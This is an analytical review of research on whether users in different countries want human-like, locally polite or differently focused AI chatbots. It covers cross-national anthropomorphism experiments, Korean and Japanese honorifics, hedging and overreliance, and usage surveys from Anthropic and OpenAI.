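Folk and colleagues acknowledge that East Asians may expect to enjoy chatbots more without actually doing so. To check, researchers have to let people talk to a chatbot. Robin Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did this in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, which reports two studies involving 3,500 people in ten countries.

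In the first study, 200 people in the United States and 100 in each of the other nine countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their national language. The conversations lasted four to five minutes and covered everyday subjects such as favourite foods and cooking mishaps. Afterwards, 68 percent of the 1,100 participants rated the chatbot as somewhat or completely human-like.

The average rating was 3.98 out of 5 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. If East Asians see technology as more human-like, Japan and South Korea should not be in the same group as the United States. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues divided the countries into these two groups after seeing the scores, which tends to exaggerate the contrast. Even so, the grouping explains only about 7 percent of the variation in individual ratings.

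Participants also said whether they would prefer an AI that was more or less human-like than the one they had just used, and 80% wanted a more human-like one. Even if that 80% included every Japanese and South Korean participant, it also included at least three quarters of participants from the other eight countries, so the preference is clearly not unique to East Asia.

Many people who ask for a human-like AI may want one that follows the conversation and replies at a natural pace, which is different from wanting a friend. When asked what had made a chatbot seem human or not, 32 percent of people mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24 percent how well it understood their perspective, and 22.5 percent its response speed. Fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness or a soul, although 75 percent rated the chatbot as conscious when a question suggested the idea. The percentages for what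 people mentioned are rough, because a language model sorted the comments into categories, and two human raters often disagreed when they sorted a sample.

### Making the chatbot more human-like

The second study was an experiment with 400 people in each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. Each person talked to one of four versions of GPT-4o, which differed in style and warmth.

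The chatbot had four versions, each either casual or neutral in style and either warm or factual. The casual versions had a human emoji and a local first name, used slang and emojis, and varied the speed and length of their replies. The neutral versions had a robot emoji and a steady, impersonal delivery. The warm versions expressed empathy, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted their personality to the user's, while the factual ones kept to the task. The researchers told participants they were talking to an AI.

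Participants rated the casual, warm version of the chatbot 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale than the neutral, factual one. Casual style alone added 0.21 points and warmth alone added 0.18. Neither made the chatbot seem more intelligent, competent or conscious. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues report that the design increased anthropomorphism across all the countries tested, but the increase on the main question, how human-like the chatbot seemed, was statistically significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States.

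The experiment measured trust partly through a game with real money. Participants received 100 points and could send any number of them to the chatbot, which received triple that amount and decided how much to return. People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human-like versions. The game may have made it hard for a friendly manner to increase trust, because participants were warned that the AI would try to maximise its own points.

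People wrote more to the most human-like version, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers found that this was because that version wrote more. A company that tracked only engagement would still count the increase as a success.

The averages conceal some differences between countries:

| Country | Ordinary chatbot seemed | Redesign significantly raised the human-likeness rating | Effects on trust and engagement that the paper highlights |
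|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | More human-like | Yes | More engagement, more trust, more willingness to use it again and see it as a friend |
| India | More human-like | No | None |
| Egypt | More human-like | No | None |
| United States | Less human-like | Yes | None |
| Germany | Less human-like | Yes | None |
| Japan | Less human-like | No | Less trust, less willingness to use it again or see it as a friend, but only with the casual, factual version |

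The Japanese result comes from a single version of the chatbot, which combined slang and emojis with a lack of warmth, so it doesn't directly refute the stereotype. Japanese participants may have disliked the informality, or the mismatch between a casual style and a chatbot that showed no interest in them. The same drop did not appear when the casual style came with warmth, so developers can't conclude that Japanese users want a machine-like AI.

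### Could the country results be chance?

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe nine measures of trust and engagement. Comparing three redesigned versions with the plain one on each measure in six countries makes 162 comparisons. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about eight would look significant even if the design had no effect anywhere. About seven effects are highlighted for Brazil and Japan, and the paper mentions no correction for multiple comparisons.

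The seven effects also aren't independent of one another. If one group happened to include a few more enthusiasts, its scores for trust, friendship and the wish to return would all rise. With about 100 people per version in each country, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.4 standard deviations, so the null results for Germany, India, Egypt and the United States don't rule out small effects.

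The researchers call the country analyses exploratory. They also meant to register their analysis plan publicly before collecting data, but an upload problem prevented it. The finding that human-like design did not increase trust in the game is based on combined data from all six countries, so it is much firmer than the contrast between Brazil and Japan.

A four-minute conversation about cooking also can't show whether someone would come to value a chatbot as a friend, because companionship develops over weeks. People may tire of a chatty AI that amused them at first, or come to find comfort in one that seemed awkward, and the change could differ by country. Novelty doesn't seem to explain how human-like people found the chatbot in the first study, since frequent and infrequent users of AI gave similar ratings. But nobody in either study had time to get used to the version they were given.

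### Where the East–West account holds and where it fails

The evidence for this account is strongest in China. Chinese respondents wanted more connection with AI than European Americans did in Ge and colleagues' survey, and they were more open to chatbots than Americans were in Folk and colleagues' second study. The two teams asked different questions but found differences in the same direction, and differences in how people use rating scales don't fully explain the results.

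The assumption that users want a more human-like AI has weak support in Japan. Japanese adults expected to enjoy chatbots more and scored higher on the anthropomorphism scale. But they disapproved of a bond with a chatbot about as much as Americans did, and those who talked to one found it no more human-like than participants in the other low-scoring countries did. Some of them liked the chatbot less when researchers made it more casual. Earlier studies of Japanese attitudes to robots were just as inconsistent.

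The best experiment, which used live conversations, can't confirm the result from China, where the survey evidence is strongest. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues planned to include a Chinese sample but had to drop it because OpenAI restricts access to its models there. Until someone runs the experiment with a Chinese model, the assumption is a plausible claim about what Chinese users say they want, and developers were wrong to extend it to a whole region.

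The religious explanation also fits poorly outside East Asia. If Christianity's sharp line between humans and everything else made people reluctant to see machines as human-like, Brazil and Mexico should have resembled the United States, but they were in the same group as India, Egypt and Indonesia. The four countries with lower ratings are the richest of the ten, so income or something related to it may matter more than religion. Differences in how people use rating scales could also produce such a split. Countries' ratings correlated moderately with their cultural distance from the United States (0.52), but the correlation was not statistically significant. Ten countries are too few to separate these explanations.

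### A test of companionship in four countries

*CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026), a larger study, looked at companionship itself. It used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot. In most of them, the chatbot was instructed to display a particular companionship behaviour, such as validating the user's feelings, describing its own emotions or claiming a relationship with the user. In others it had no such instruction. After a first study with 628 Americans, the researchers had 3,646 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Nigeria rate the chatbots.

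Companionship behaviours lowered liking, perceived humanness and two kinds of trust, but the effects were tiny, with coefficients between −0.03 and −0.06. Users' reactions did not differ significantly between the four countries. Claims of a relationship, such as calling the user "my darling", lowered all four ratings.

Indians and Nigerians did trust the chatbots more than Americans, with or without companionship behaviours, and Nigerians also found them more likable and human-like. Participants in India and Nigeria also gave high ratings in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study. But this gives developers no reason to make the chatbot friendlier in those countries. If Nigerians rate every version higher, their high ratings don't show which version they prefer.

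The participants in this study read other people's conversations, and an endearment that pleases the person who receives it may embarrass a reader. The comparison was also weakened because, according to an automated check, the chatbots validated users in 57 percent of the conversations where they hadn't been told to. The sample included no East Asian country, so the study can't test the original assumption, but it does count against the broader assumption that non-Western users in general welcome a companion.

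Usage data are also inconclusive. The Chinese companion chatbot XiaoIce has had more than 600 million registered users, according to figures that Folk and colleagues cite. Registrations don't show how many people kept using it, although the figure is often taken as a sign of Chinese enthusiasm. A comparison would also need similar figures for a product that was equally available and well promoted elsewhere. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, notes that existing evidence on AI use comes almost entirely from high-income countries. It also cites research by Phang, Lampe and colleagues in which a small subset of users accounted for most emotional use of ChatGPT. If that holds elsewhere, a country could have unusually many devoted users of companion chatbots even if most people there don't want one.

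### Who wants a human-like AI?

Differences within countries are easier to find. In the American part of CompanionSim, companionship behaviours made women like and trust the chatbots less, while men showed no significant change. Older participants also reacted more negatively than younger ones. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that human-like behaviour was one of the few truly controversial subjects in people's written instructions to AI, with some asking for it and others for the opposite.

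Personal needs and beliefs seem to matter too. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), six user characteristics together explained 35 percent of the variation in how much people anthropomorphized a companion chatbot. That is about five times the share explained by the two groups of countries in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study. The comparison overstates the role of individual characteristics, because they included beliefs about whether AI is conscious, which are close to anthropomorphism itself. But they also included the desire for social connection, which is unrelated to AI and which a country prompt can't reveal.

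## Do local readers prefer answers adapted to local rules of politeness?

Developers have to choose how formal a chatbot is in Korean, whereas they can leave its human-likeness unchanged if they don't know what Korean users want. Korean verb endings express the speaker's relationship to the listener, so almost every sentence implies that the chatbot is the user's friend or inferior. Developers face a similar choice in Japanese. Tone is therefore the strongest case for regional adjustment, because English has no neutral default to carry over.

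*Who Is Missing?* (Kwak, An and Park, 2022) gives the example of "Have you had lunch?" A Korean can ask a friend *Bap meogeosseo?* but would ask someone who deserves respect *Siksa hasyeotseumnikka?* or, more respectfully still, *Jinji deusyeotseumnikka?* Even the word for the meal changes, whereas an English speaker can ask a brother or a boss in the same words. Hindi speakers also have to choose how respectfully to refer to people outside the conversation. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains that "She is a doctor" has to be either respectful (*ve chikitsak hain*) or plain (*vaha chikitsak hai*).

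Korean speakers have to choose a speech level, but the grammar doesn't settle which level people want from a machine, which has no age or job title. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026), a test of Korean in-car assistants by the university KAIST and BMW, assumes that the wrong level damages a premium brand. It measures whether a model keeps to the level it was given, not which level drivers prefer. Models often failed to keep to the level. Models used as judges agreed with human judges only 69 percent of the time until the researchers added a mechanical check of verb endings, which raised agreement to 94 percent. A developer could therefore choose the right level and not notice that the model fails to use it.

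### Five emails to a Japanese boss

Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) ran the most direct test of adapted politeness in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*. They knew of no earlier study that asked readers to judge how well a language model's translations fit their culture. Employees of a large technology company wrote five emails in American English, each from a subordinate to a supervisor. The emails asked for a deadline extension, declined an out-of-hours event, disagreed with an unrealistic timeline, apologised for sending the wrong data, and thanked the supervisor for approving a proposal.

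GPT-4.5 translated each email into Japanese using three different prompts. The first asked only for a translation. The second told the model to act as a translator who knew Japanese business etiquette, said that an American subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor, and asked for a polite, respectful tone. The third added explicit rules, such as addressing superiors by surname and job title, opening and closing with set phrases, and avoiding direct refusals.

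Fifty native speakers read all 15 translations in random order, imagining themselves as the supervisor. They rated whether the politeness, directness and formality were appropriate, and how willing they would be to grant the request in the email.

| Prompt | Appropriateness (1 to 7) | Willingness to comply (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain translation | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Audience described | 5.72 | 5.55 |
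| Audience described, plus etiquette rules | 5.83 | 5.64 |

Both adapted versions, one based on a description of the audience and one that added etiquette rules, were rated significantly more appropriate than plain translation. Adding the rules did not significantly increase appropriateness over describing the audience alone (p = 0.33). Willingness to comply differed significantly only between plain translation and the version with etiquette rules.

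Judging by the reported figures, the rules could plausibly have added anything from nothing to about a quarter of a point. But about two thirds of the improvement came without them, and readers already found the plain translations fairly appropriate. A developer therefore has little reason to write a long list of customs for a language that the model knows well. Tenzer and colleagues expect detailed instructions to matter more for languages with less training data, but they didn't test this.

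It is less clear why the second prompt worked, because it gave the reader's rank and explicitly asked for politeness as well as naming the reader's country. A translator into any language would want to know that the recipient is the sender's boss. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a prompt saying only that the user is in Japan would help.

### What the model changed

Under the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 kept the Americans' first names and added a respectful suffix such as *-san*. Under the second prompt it switched to surnames, and under the third it added job titles. The third prompt also described Japan as "high-context, high power-distance, and collectivist", terms that partly come from Hofstede, and described people there as often communicating indirectly. But the emails' directness barely changed. Each version contained only four to six phrases that could be coded for directness,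 so the researchers may have missed a modest shift. Even so, the higher ratings probably came more from names, titles and set phrases than from indirectness, the trait that guides to Japanese business culture tend to stress.

One change went beyond tone. In the English request for an extension, the sender explained that a colleague's dashboard was out of date. Under the third prompt, the Japanese version added a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly", so the sender took some of the blame. Japanese readers may well expect such modesty, but the sender might not want to admit to a mistake in writing. The readers couldn't take this into account because they never saw the English originals. OpenAI's rule that localization may change tone but not substance would be hard to apply here, because admitting fault is the polite way to make the request.

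Readers liked the adapted emails slightly more on average, but disagreed about them roughly as much as they did about the plain translations. Tenzer and colleagues report standard deviations for appropriateness of 0.83 for plain translation, 0.91 for the second prompt and 0.84 for the third. These figures don't support their suggestion that readers agreed more as the instructions became more detailed.

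The result is hard to apply to chatbots, mainly because the readers judged an employee's email to a boss and weren't asked how a chatbot should speak to them. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that users' messages to human agents were 14.5 percent more polite and formal than their messages to AI assistants. That doesn't show how politely users want a chatbot to write to them, but it is a reason to test chatbots separately. The sample was also narrow, since 41 of the 50 readers were women and the average age was 44.

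### When a chatbot copies its user

ChatGPT's default tone in Korean seems to have bothered one user because it copied the user's casual speech. In a forum post, the user said they had thought of ChatGPT as an assistant and felt "a bit offended" when it started answering casual speech with casual speech, then joked about having to see it as more of a friend. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha et al., 2025) cites the post to support its statement that Korean users look for workarounds to keep models formal. But the post describes no workaround, and one person's reaction can't show how many Koreans mind casual replies.

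Testers from Korea's AI safety institute viewed the same behaviour more favourably. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), they noted that two models adjusted their honorific or informal tone to the wording of Korean requests, and they mentioned this as part of the models' fluency. Both reactions make sense, because whether a model should copy the user's tone depends on which relationship the user has in mind. Two friends can speak casually to each other, while a customer who speaks casually to a shop assistant may still expect politeness in return.

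Korea Telecom designed its voice agent around an unequal relationship with callers. The agent spoke politely and humbly throughout, but the company used its opening line to invite callers to give casual commands, such as an order to change how they pay for their internet. Ahn, Kim and colleagues studied 200 customer calls from 2022 in *How do AI and human users interact?* and found that only about 10 percent of callers gave such commands, while more than half said only keywords. Callers may have used keywords because they were quicker, not because they objected to commanding a machine. The company also chose equal numbers of successful and failed calls, so the percentages may not hold for all its customers. Still, the invitation to speak casually had little visible effect on how callers spoke.

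Copying the user's script would also suit some Arabic speakers better than others. *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (2026) asked people which script they use to reply to messages in Arabic script and in Arabizi (Arabic written in Latin letters). Egyptians leaned towards Arabic script in reply to both, while Algerians and Lebanese tended to match the script they received. Tunisians and Moroccans were more likely than the others to reply to both in Arabizi. The survey was about messages between people, but it gives developers a reason not to assume that one rule for copying will suit all speakers of a language.

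### When users want less formality

Developers can also make a model too formal. Korea JoongAng Daily's *In perception-driven Korea, even breakup texts are crafted with ChatGPT* (2025) reports that early versions of ChatGPT saw limited use in Korea because their phrasing was awkward and their tone overly formal, and that ChatGPT's appeal grew as its Korean became more conversational. The newer models were also better in many other ways, so tone may explain only part of the growth. A student told the newspaper that ChatGPT gets the tone right, "polite but not stiff", but she was describing the messages it drafts for her to send to others.

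OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) acknowledges that ChatGPT's style in Japanese and Korean can still sound "stilted or overly literal". Oh and colleagues give the example of a model that answers with a casual Korean version of "Good question!", which is grammatical but awkward because it follows the habits of English conversation. Making the chatbot more casual or more formal would leave the borrowed phrase in place, so a complaint about stiffness isn't necessarily a wish for casual speech.

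*Arabic Chatbot Technologies in Education* (2025) reviewed ten educational chatbots and found that almost all used Modern Standard Arabic, a formal variety that differs considerably from everyday speech, while one used Saudi dialect. Developers chose these varieties, and students might prefer either. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025) argues that researchers still need to find out which varieties people want to use with technology. The same person might want standard Arabic for one purpose, a local variety for another, and English or French for a third.

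*What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (2024), a survey of German dialect speakers, found that they generally preferred tools that understand dialect to tools that produce it. A virtual assistant that they could speak to in dialect was among the most popular ideas. Attitudes differed across communities and individuals. A developer who has a chatbot answer in Bavarian, for example, might therefore be giving many users something they want less than being understood in Bavarian.

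The right degree of informality also depends on the task. *Mind the Style* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that a friendly or informal style can make a chatbot feel more socially present, but people may find it unsuitable when they are trying to get something done. This fits the Japanese result in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment, where slang and emojis put people off only when the chatbot was otherwise strictly factual.

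### Hedges that readers discount

Matching local style may not have the effect a developer intends. Japanese speakers use expressions like "I think" and "maybe" more often than English speakers do. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested how GPT-4o and two Llama models express certainty when answering thousands of exam questions in five languages. GPT-4o broadly followed local habits. It hedged in 59 percent of its Japanese answers, and it used strong expressions of certainty in 80 percent of its Mandarin answers, compared with 42 percent of its English ones.

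The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and Japanese, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and French. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in each of their two languages, with only the opening of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...". For each question, they chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer themselves.

People relied on the answer more in Japanese than in English, whether its opening was weak, moderate or strong. The same people were tested in both languages, so differences between Japanese and English speakers can't explain the result. They apparently took a Japanese "I think" partly as politeness, and so less as a warning. German and French hedges had much the same effect as English ones.

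The researchers also estimated how often strong wording would mislead people. Participants relied on 79 percent of strongly worded answers in Japanese and 66 percent in English. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 15 percent of the time in Japanese and 11 percent in English. Multiplying these rates suggests that about 12 percent of strongly worded answers in Japanese and 7 percent in English would be both wrong and relied on. These estimates don't account for how often GPT-4o uses strong wording in each language.

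Rathi and colleagues measured reliance, so their results don't show which style people preferred. A Japanese reader may like a softly worded answer and still not notice that it expresses doubt. A developer who adds hedges to suit Japanese taste would need a clearer way to tell users that an answer may be wrong.

### Whose politeness?

Local usage isn't always a standard that users would endorse. Mukherjee and colleagues examined 10,000 Wikipedia articles in Hindi and 10,000 in Bengali. The ratios they report imply that Hindi articles used respectful forms for about 82 percent of men but only 68 percent of women, compared with 88 and 85 percent in Bengali. Malala Yousafzai, for example, received the respectful form in Bengali but not in Hindi. The six language models they tested departed from Wikipedia's usage. That may not be a failure of localization, because a model that reproduced the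 Hindi pattern would speak less respectfully of women, and the researchers didn't ask Hindi speakers whether they want that.

Politeness rules also vary among people who share a language. Kwak and colleagues note that honorific speech in Korea depends largely on age. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) cites research showing that age affects how directly Germans make requests, and that "please" is routine in British English while Americans often avoid it, especially when one person has power over the other. A language setting doesn't give a developer the user's age or the relationship the user expects.

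Users can specify some of their preferences themselves. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes settings for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji, which work alongside the user's custom instructions. A Korean user could use those instructions to ask for polite speech at all times. Developers could also ask every new Korean user which speech level they prefer, much as Apple asks English speakers to choose a voice for Siri, although developers would still have to choose a speech level for the question itself.

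## What do people in different regions use AI for and hope for from it?

A chatbot can address a Korean user at the right speech level and still be poor at the task the user wants help with. Developers make assumptions about tasks as well as tone. They may expect students in India to want a tutor, traders in Nigeria to want business advice, and busy professionals in Denmark to want help with their calendars. These expectations can influence which features a company builds for a country and what it emphasises in its prompts for that country.

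### Eighty thousand interviews

The largest body of evidence is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026), which draws on interviews with 80,508 users of its chatbot, Claude, in 159 countries and 70 languages. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Claude asked everyone the same main questions, such as "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?", and based its follow-up questions on their answers.

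Claude also classified the interviews. It assigned each person a single main hope but as many concerns as it found, and rated their overall attitude to AI from 1 to 7.

| Main hope | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Professional excellence (doing better, more meaningful work) | 18.8% |
| Personal transformation (growth, health, emotional support) | 13.7% |
| Life management (schedules, mental load) | 13.5% |
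| Time freedom | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Societal transformation (curing disease, reducing poverty) | 9.4% |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% |
| Creative expression | 5.6% |

The categories overlap more than the table suggests. Many people first talked about productivity and mentioned something else only when the interviewer asked what being more productive would make possible. An office worker in Colombia valued efficiency because it had given them time to cook with their mother. Claude could reasonably have classified that answer as either professional excellence or time freedom.

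The ranking therefore depends partly on how much the interviewer probed. If people in some countries are more willing to tell an AI about their families, or if Claude asks different follow-up questions in different languages, the interviews could show regional differences in hopes where none exist.

### How much the regions differed

People in nearly every region had the same leading concerns: unreliable answers (27 percent overall), jobs and the economy (22 percent) and the loss of human autonomy (22 percent). These are some of the hopes and concerns that varied more:

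| | All users | Regions that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Hope: personal transformation | 14% | East Asia 19% |
| Hope: financial independence | 10% | East Asia 15% |
| Hope: learning and growth | 8% | Central Asia 14%, South Asia 13% |
| Concern: surveillance and privacy | 13% | Western Europe 17%, East Asia 7% |
| Concern: gaps in governance | 15% | Oceania 19%, North America 18%, East Asia 12% |
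| Concern: losing the ability to think for oneself | 16% | East Asia 18% |
| Concern: loss of meaning | 12% | East Asia 13% |
| No concerns | 11% | Sub-Saharan Africa 18%, North America 8% |

Entrepreneurship appealed most in Africa, South and Central Asia, the Middle East and Latin America, where people saw AI as a way to start a business without much capital. Help with managing daily life appealed most in rich Western countries.

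With about 10,000 interviews in East Asia, a gap of five percentage points is too large to be due to chance. But 81 percent of the East Asian users had a main hope other than personal transformation. The Central Asian figures are less certain because they come from fewer than 500 people and have a margin of error of at least three points.

Anthropic concludes that people in the West worry about who owns and controls AI, while people in East Asia worry more about how using it affects them personally. The claim about the West has good support, since Western Europeans mentioned surveillance more than twice as often as East Asians did. The evidence for the claim about East Asia is weaker, because it rests on differences of one or two points from the worldwide figures.

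Attitudes to AI varied even less. Overall, 67 percent of people were positive, and no country fell below 60 percent. The share who were not positive, including those who were neutral, ranged from 24 percent in Sub-Saharan Africa to 36 percent in Western Europe. Based on Anthropic's rounded sample sizes, region explains only about half a percent of the variation in whether a person was positive. Yes-or-no measures understate differences in underlying attitudes, but this result still gives little support to the idea that some cultures are optimistic about AI and others pessimistic.

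East Asians were also no keener on AI than North Americans. In both regions, 34.5 percent weren't positive about it. This counts against the idea that East Asians in general welcome machines, though the evidence for that idea is strongest in mainland China, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

East Asia's interest in personal transformation does not show a wish for companionship either. Among everyone in that category, 24 percent wanted a partner to think with, 21 percent wanted mental health support and 5 percent wanted a romantic connection, so romance was the main hope of fewer than one person in a hundred overall. Financial independence, which also appealed most in East Asia, is a practical goal, although some people there connected it with family duty. One Korean user wanted money to support their parents in retirement.

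### Users are not the public

Claude users aren't representative of their countries' populations. Anthropic (2026) also commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, weighted to match the population aged 16 and over. Each person chose three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases was the most common choice, picked by 48 percent, and therapy and reducing loneliness were the least common. Only 9 percent of Claude users had named solving society's problems as their main hope.

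Some of this contrast arises because the interviewer asked what AI would do "for you" and Claude recorded only one hope per person. But in the American survey, users and non-users gave different answers to the same question. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54 percent worried about job losses, compared with 70 percent of those who didn't use AI at all.

Claude's users are also a much smaller share of the population in some countries than in others. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its working-age population would predict, compared with 0.27 times for India and 0.2 times for Nigeria. The Nigerians interviewed were therefore probably less typical of their country than the Singaporeans were of theirs, and perhaps more enthusiastic about technology. Anthropic gives this as one possible reason for the optimism in poorer countries.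 Another is that people whose workplaces have used little AI have had less reason to fear it.

In a later survey, Anthropic (2026) linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their use of Claude. Only 12 percent were women, and roughly 30 percent worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American workers. Anthropic excluded infrequent users, so the sample probably exaggerates the imbalance among Claude users as a whole.

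### When income looks like culture

Usage records don't depend on what people choose to tell an interviewer. For its January report, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from one week in November 2025. Coursework made up a larger share of conversations in poorer countries, while work and personal matters made up larger shares in richer ones.

Anthropic offers simpler explanations for this than a stronger devotion to education in poorer countries. Students can manage with the free version of Claude, while professional programmers may need to pay for more. People in rich countries may have more free time and steadier internet connections for casual use. And AI may spread first among people with a specific need for it, then among everyone else.

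The stage of adoption alone can create a national difference. Suppose that in two countries, new users devote 30 percent of their conversations to coursework and experienced users devote 15 percent. If new users account for 80 percent of conversations in country A and 20 percent in country B, coursework makes up 27 percent of all conversations in A and 18 percent in B, even though people with the same experience behave the same way in both countries. A developer could detect this by comparing users who joined at the same time.

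People's use changes as they gain experience. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after joining, users had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first four weeks. This count is cumulative, so it doesn't show that people use ChatGPT for twice as many things in a typical month. But they also sent 50 percent more messages a day. Since the number of users has grown fastest in less developed countries, a larger share of users there are probably beginners.

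Occupation matters too. Among US states, the share of workers in computing and mathematics accounts for nearly two thirds of the variation in how much people use Claude. In the 81,000 interviews, Anthropic found that people early in their careers and people in the occupations AI affects most worried more about jobs. If a country's users are mostly young programmers, their worry may look like a national trait.

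### How quickly national patterns change

In August 2026 OpenAI published its first country-by-country figures on what people do with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that 7.8 percent of messages worldwide in the second quarter involved making, finding or analysing images and other media. The share was more than 10 percent in Brazil and Colombia.

The figures don't establish that Latin Americans are more visual or playful, because they don't show whether people were making jokes for friends or advertisements for a shop. Media use had grown worldwide since April, when OpenAI released a new image generator, so part of the gap may reflect how quickly people in each country discovered it. Differences in who uses ChatGPT could also contribute. Brazil and Colombia are among the countries where messages from people with typically female names most outnumber those from people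 with typically male names, while the reverse is true in Pakistan and Bangladesh.

The mix of users in a region can change within months. In France and Czechia, people aged 35 and over increased their share of messages by more than 10 percentage points in a year. Although French culture is unlikely to have changed that much in the same period, a regional adjustment based on last year's French users may already be wrong for current ones.

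The latest release, OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, runs to September 2026 and covers only accounts that individuals manage. OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresents business and technical use. If employers in one country buy subscriptions for their staff and employers in another don't, the first country will look less interested in using AI for work in the data.

What people use AI for also changes with the day of the week. Anthropic found that personal matters made up around 35 percent of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends. A country prompt stays the same all week, so it doesn't account for this change.

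### A better answer, in any manner

Many users seem to need local knowledge more than a local personality. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* examined 37,845 conversations from 2023 to 2025. Translation was the most common specific task, and questions about Australia often concerned its laws, regulators, schools and public services. In 2025 Anthropic reported that people in Brazil used Claude for translation and language learning about six times as much as the global average.

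The Australian study also describes Australians as unusually focused on work, but that finding is weaker. The researchers compared Australians in WildChat, whose users got free access in return for sharing their conversations, with ChatGPT users worldwide. The difference may arise because WildChat attracts people with work to do. Comparing the Australians with other WildChat users would have been fairer.

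Cohere's June 2026 survey gives a clearer sign that users put quality first. Of the participants whose main language wasn't English, 89.5 percent said they switched to another language when they used AI, most often English, mainly because they expected better and more accurate answers. By switching, they also gave up any politeness or humour a developer had adapted to their own language.

The participants' examples of failure support this, since a warmer or more formal tone would not have corrected the answers. One participant couldn't find out whether the number 11 tram was running when asking in the Kajkavian dialect of Croatian, although a similar question in English about a Toronto line, using its local nickname, got a correct answer. Another asked in English what a wedding costs and got a figure unrelated to prices in Egypt.

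However, the 89.5 percent represents only about 60 of the 81 volunteers. Half of the participants worked in technology or engineering, where English is common, and most were fully fluent in it. People who can't write English don't have the option of using it. People with existing complaints about AI and culture may also have been more likely to volunteer. The result is good evidence that some skilled users put quality before language, but it can't show how many people in any country do.

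A company that adapts its chatbot to the language of each request will treat people who switch to English as ordinary English speakers. Its records of their own languages will then come disproportionately from people who can't switch or don't want to.

### Guessing a country's favourite topics

Developers who lack usage data might ask a language model what interests people in a country. Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025), in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, tested models' guesses against questions that people in 18 countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers. They measured interest by the number of questions on each of 16 topics, then told six models to rank the topics from each country's perspective.

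A rank correlation of 1 means a model put the topics in the right order, 0 means its order was unrelated to the real one, and −1 means its order was exactly reversed. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, had the highest average, at only 0.17. The other five models, including GPT-5 at −0.22, all had negative averages, so a random order would have done slightly better on average.

Llama's guesses were most accurate where people's interests matched a stereotype. It did relatively well for Argentina and Brazil, where people favoured family and entertainment, and for France, where they favoured the arts. It did badly for the United Kingdom, where people asked more about the arts than about politics. Borah and colleagues inferred this pattern from reading the rankings and did not measure how stereotypical each country's interests were. With 16 topics, two unrelated rankings typically have a correlation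 of about 0.26 in either direction, so the differences between individual countries may be due to chance.

The models may have mispredicted what people ask on Yahoo! Answers in any country, so much of their error may have little to do with culture. Averaged across countries, they ranked family and entertainment near the top, while the real users asked more about the arts, beauty and business. To isolate the regional error, researchers would need to test whether a model can identify which topics are more popular in a country than elsewhere.

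Borah and colleagues listed seven patterns that researchers traditionally expect, such as more individualism in Western countries and more indirect communication in Asia and Latin America, but users' questions clearly followed only two of them. The test was crude because it counted types of words after machine translation, and people may follow local norms less on an anonymous website. The users were also asking other people, not an AI, on a site that closed before ChatGPT existed. Even so, the questions would have given a developer little support for planning a product around the seven patterns.

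### When people can reject the purpose itself

Usage records and rankings of topics leave out uses that people don't want at all. Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues (2025), in *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues*, gave 30 laypeople in Nigeria, 23 in Japan and 23 in Germany the chance to reject uses of AI. In workshops of three and a half or six hours, participants tried generative AI and worked out what part, if any, it should play in education, public services or the arts. They then considered the risks and proposed conditions AI would have to meet to benefit society.

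Groups this small can't show how common a wish is in a country, and people who spend hours discussing a technology may come to want different things from it than people who just use it. But participants could raise requirements no developer had thought of, which is an advantage over a preference study.

The researchers give the example of an advertisement for Google's Gemini in which a father uses the chatbot to help his daughter write a fan letter to an athlete. Critics objected that the girl would learn more, and the letter would mean more, if she wrote it herself. Google had misjudged what people in its home market wanted AI to do, so distance from users can't be the only reason developers guess wrong.

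### Which assumptions about purpose hold up?

The best-supported assumption is that users in poorer countries are more likely to want help with studying. Both the interviews and the usage records support it, even though they measure different things. The evidence that these users are also more likely to want help starting a business comes mainly from the interviews. An entrepreneur in Cameroon said that AI took 30 seconds to find a payment platform available in the region, which would otherwise have taken a month.

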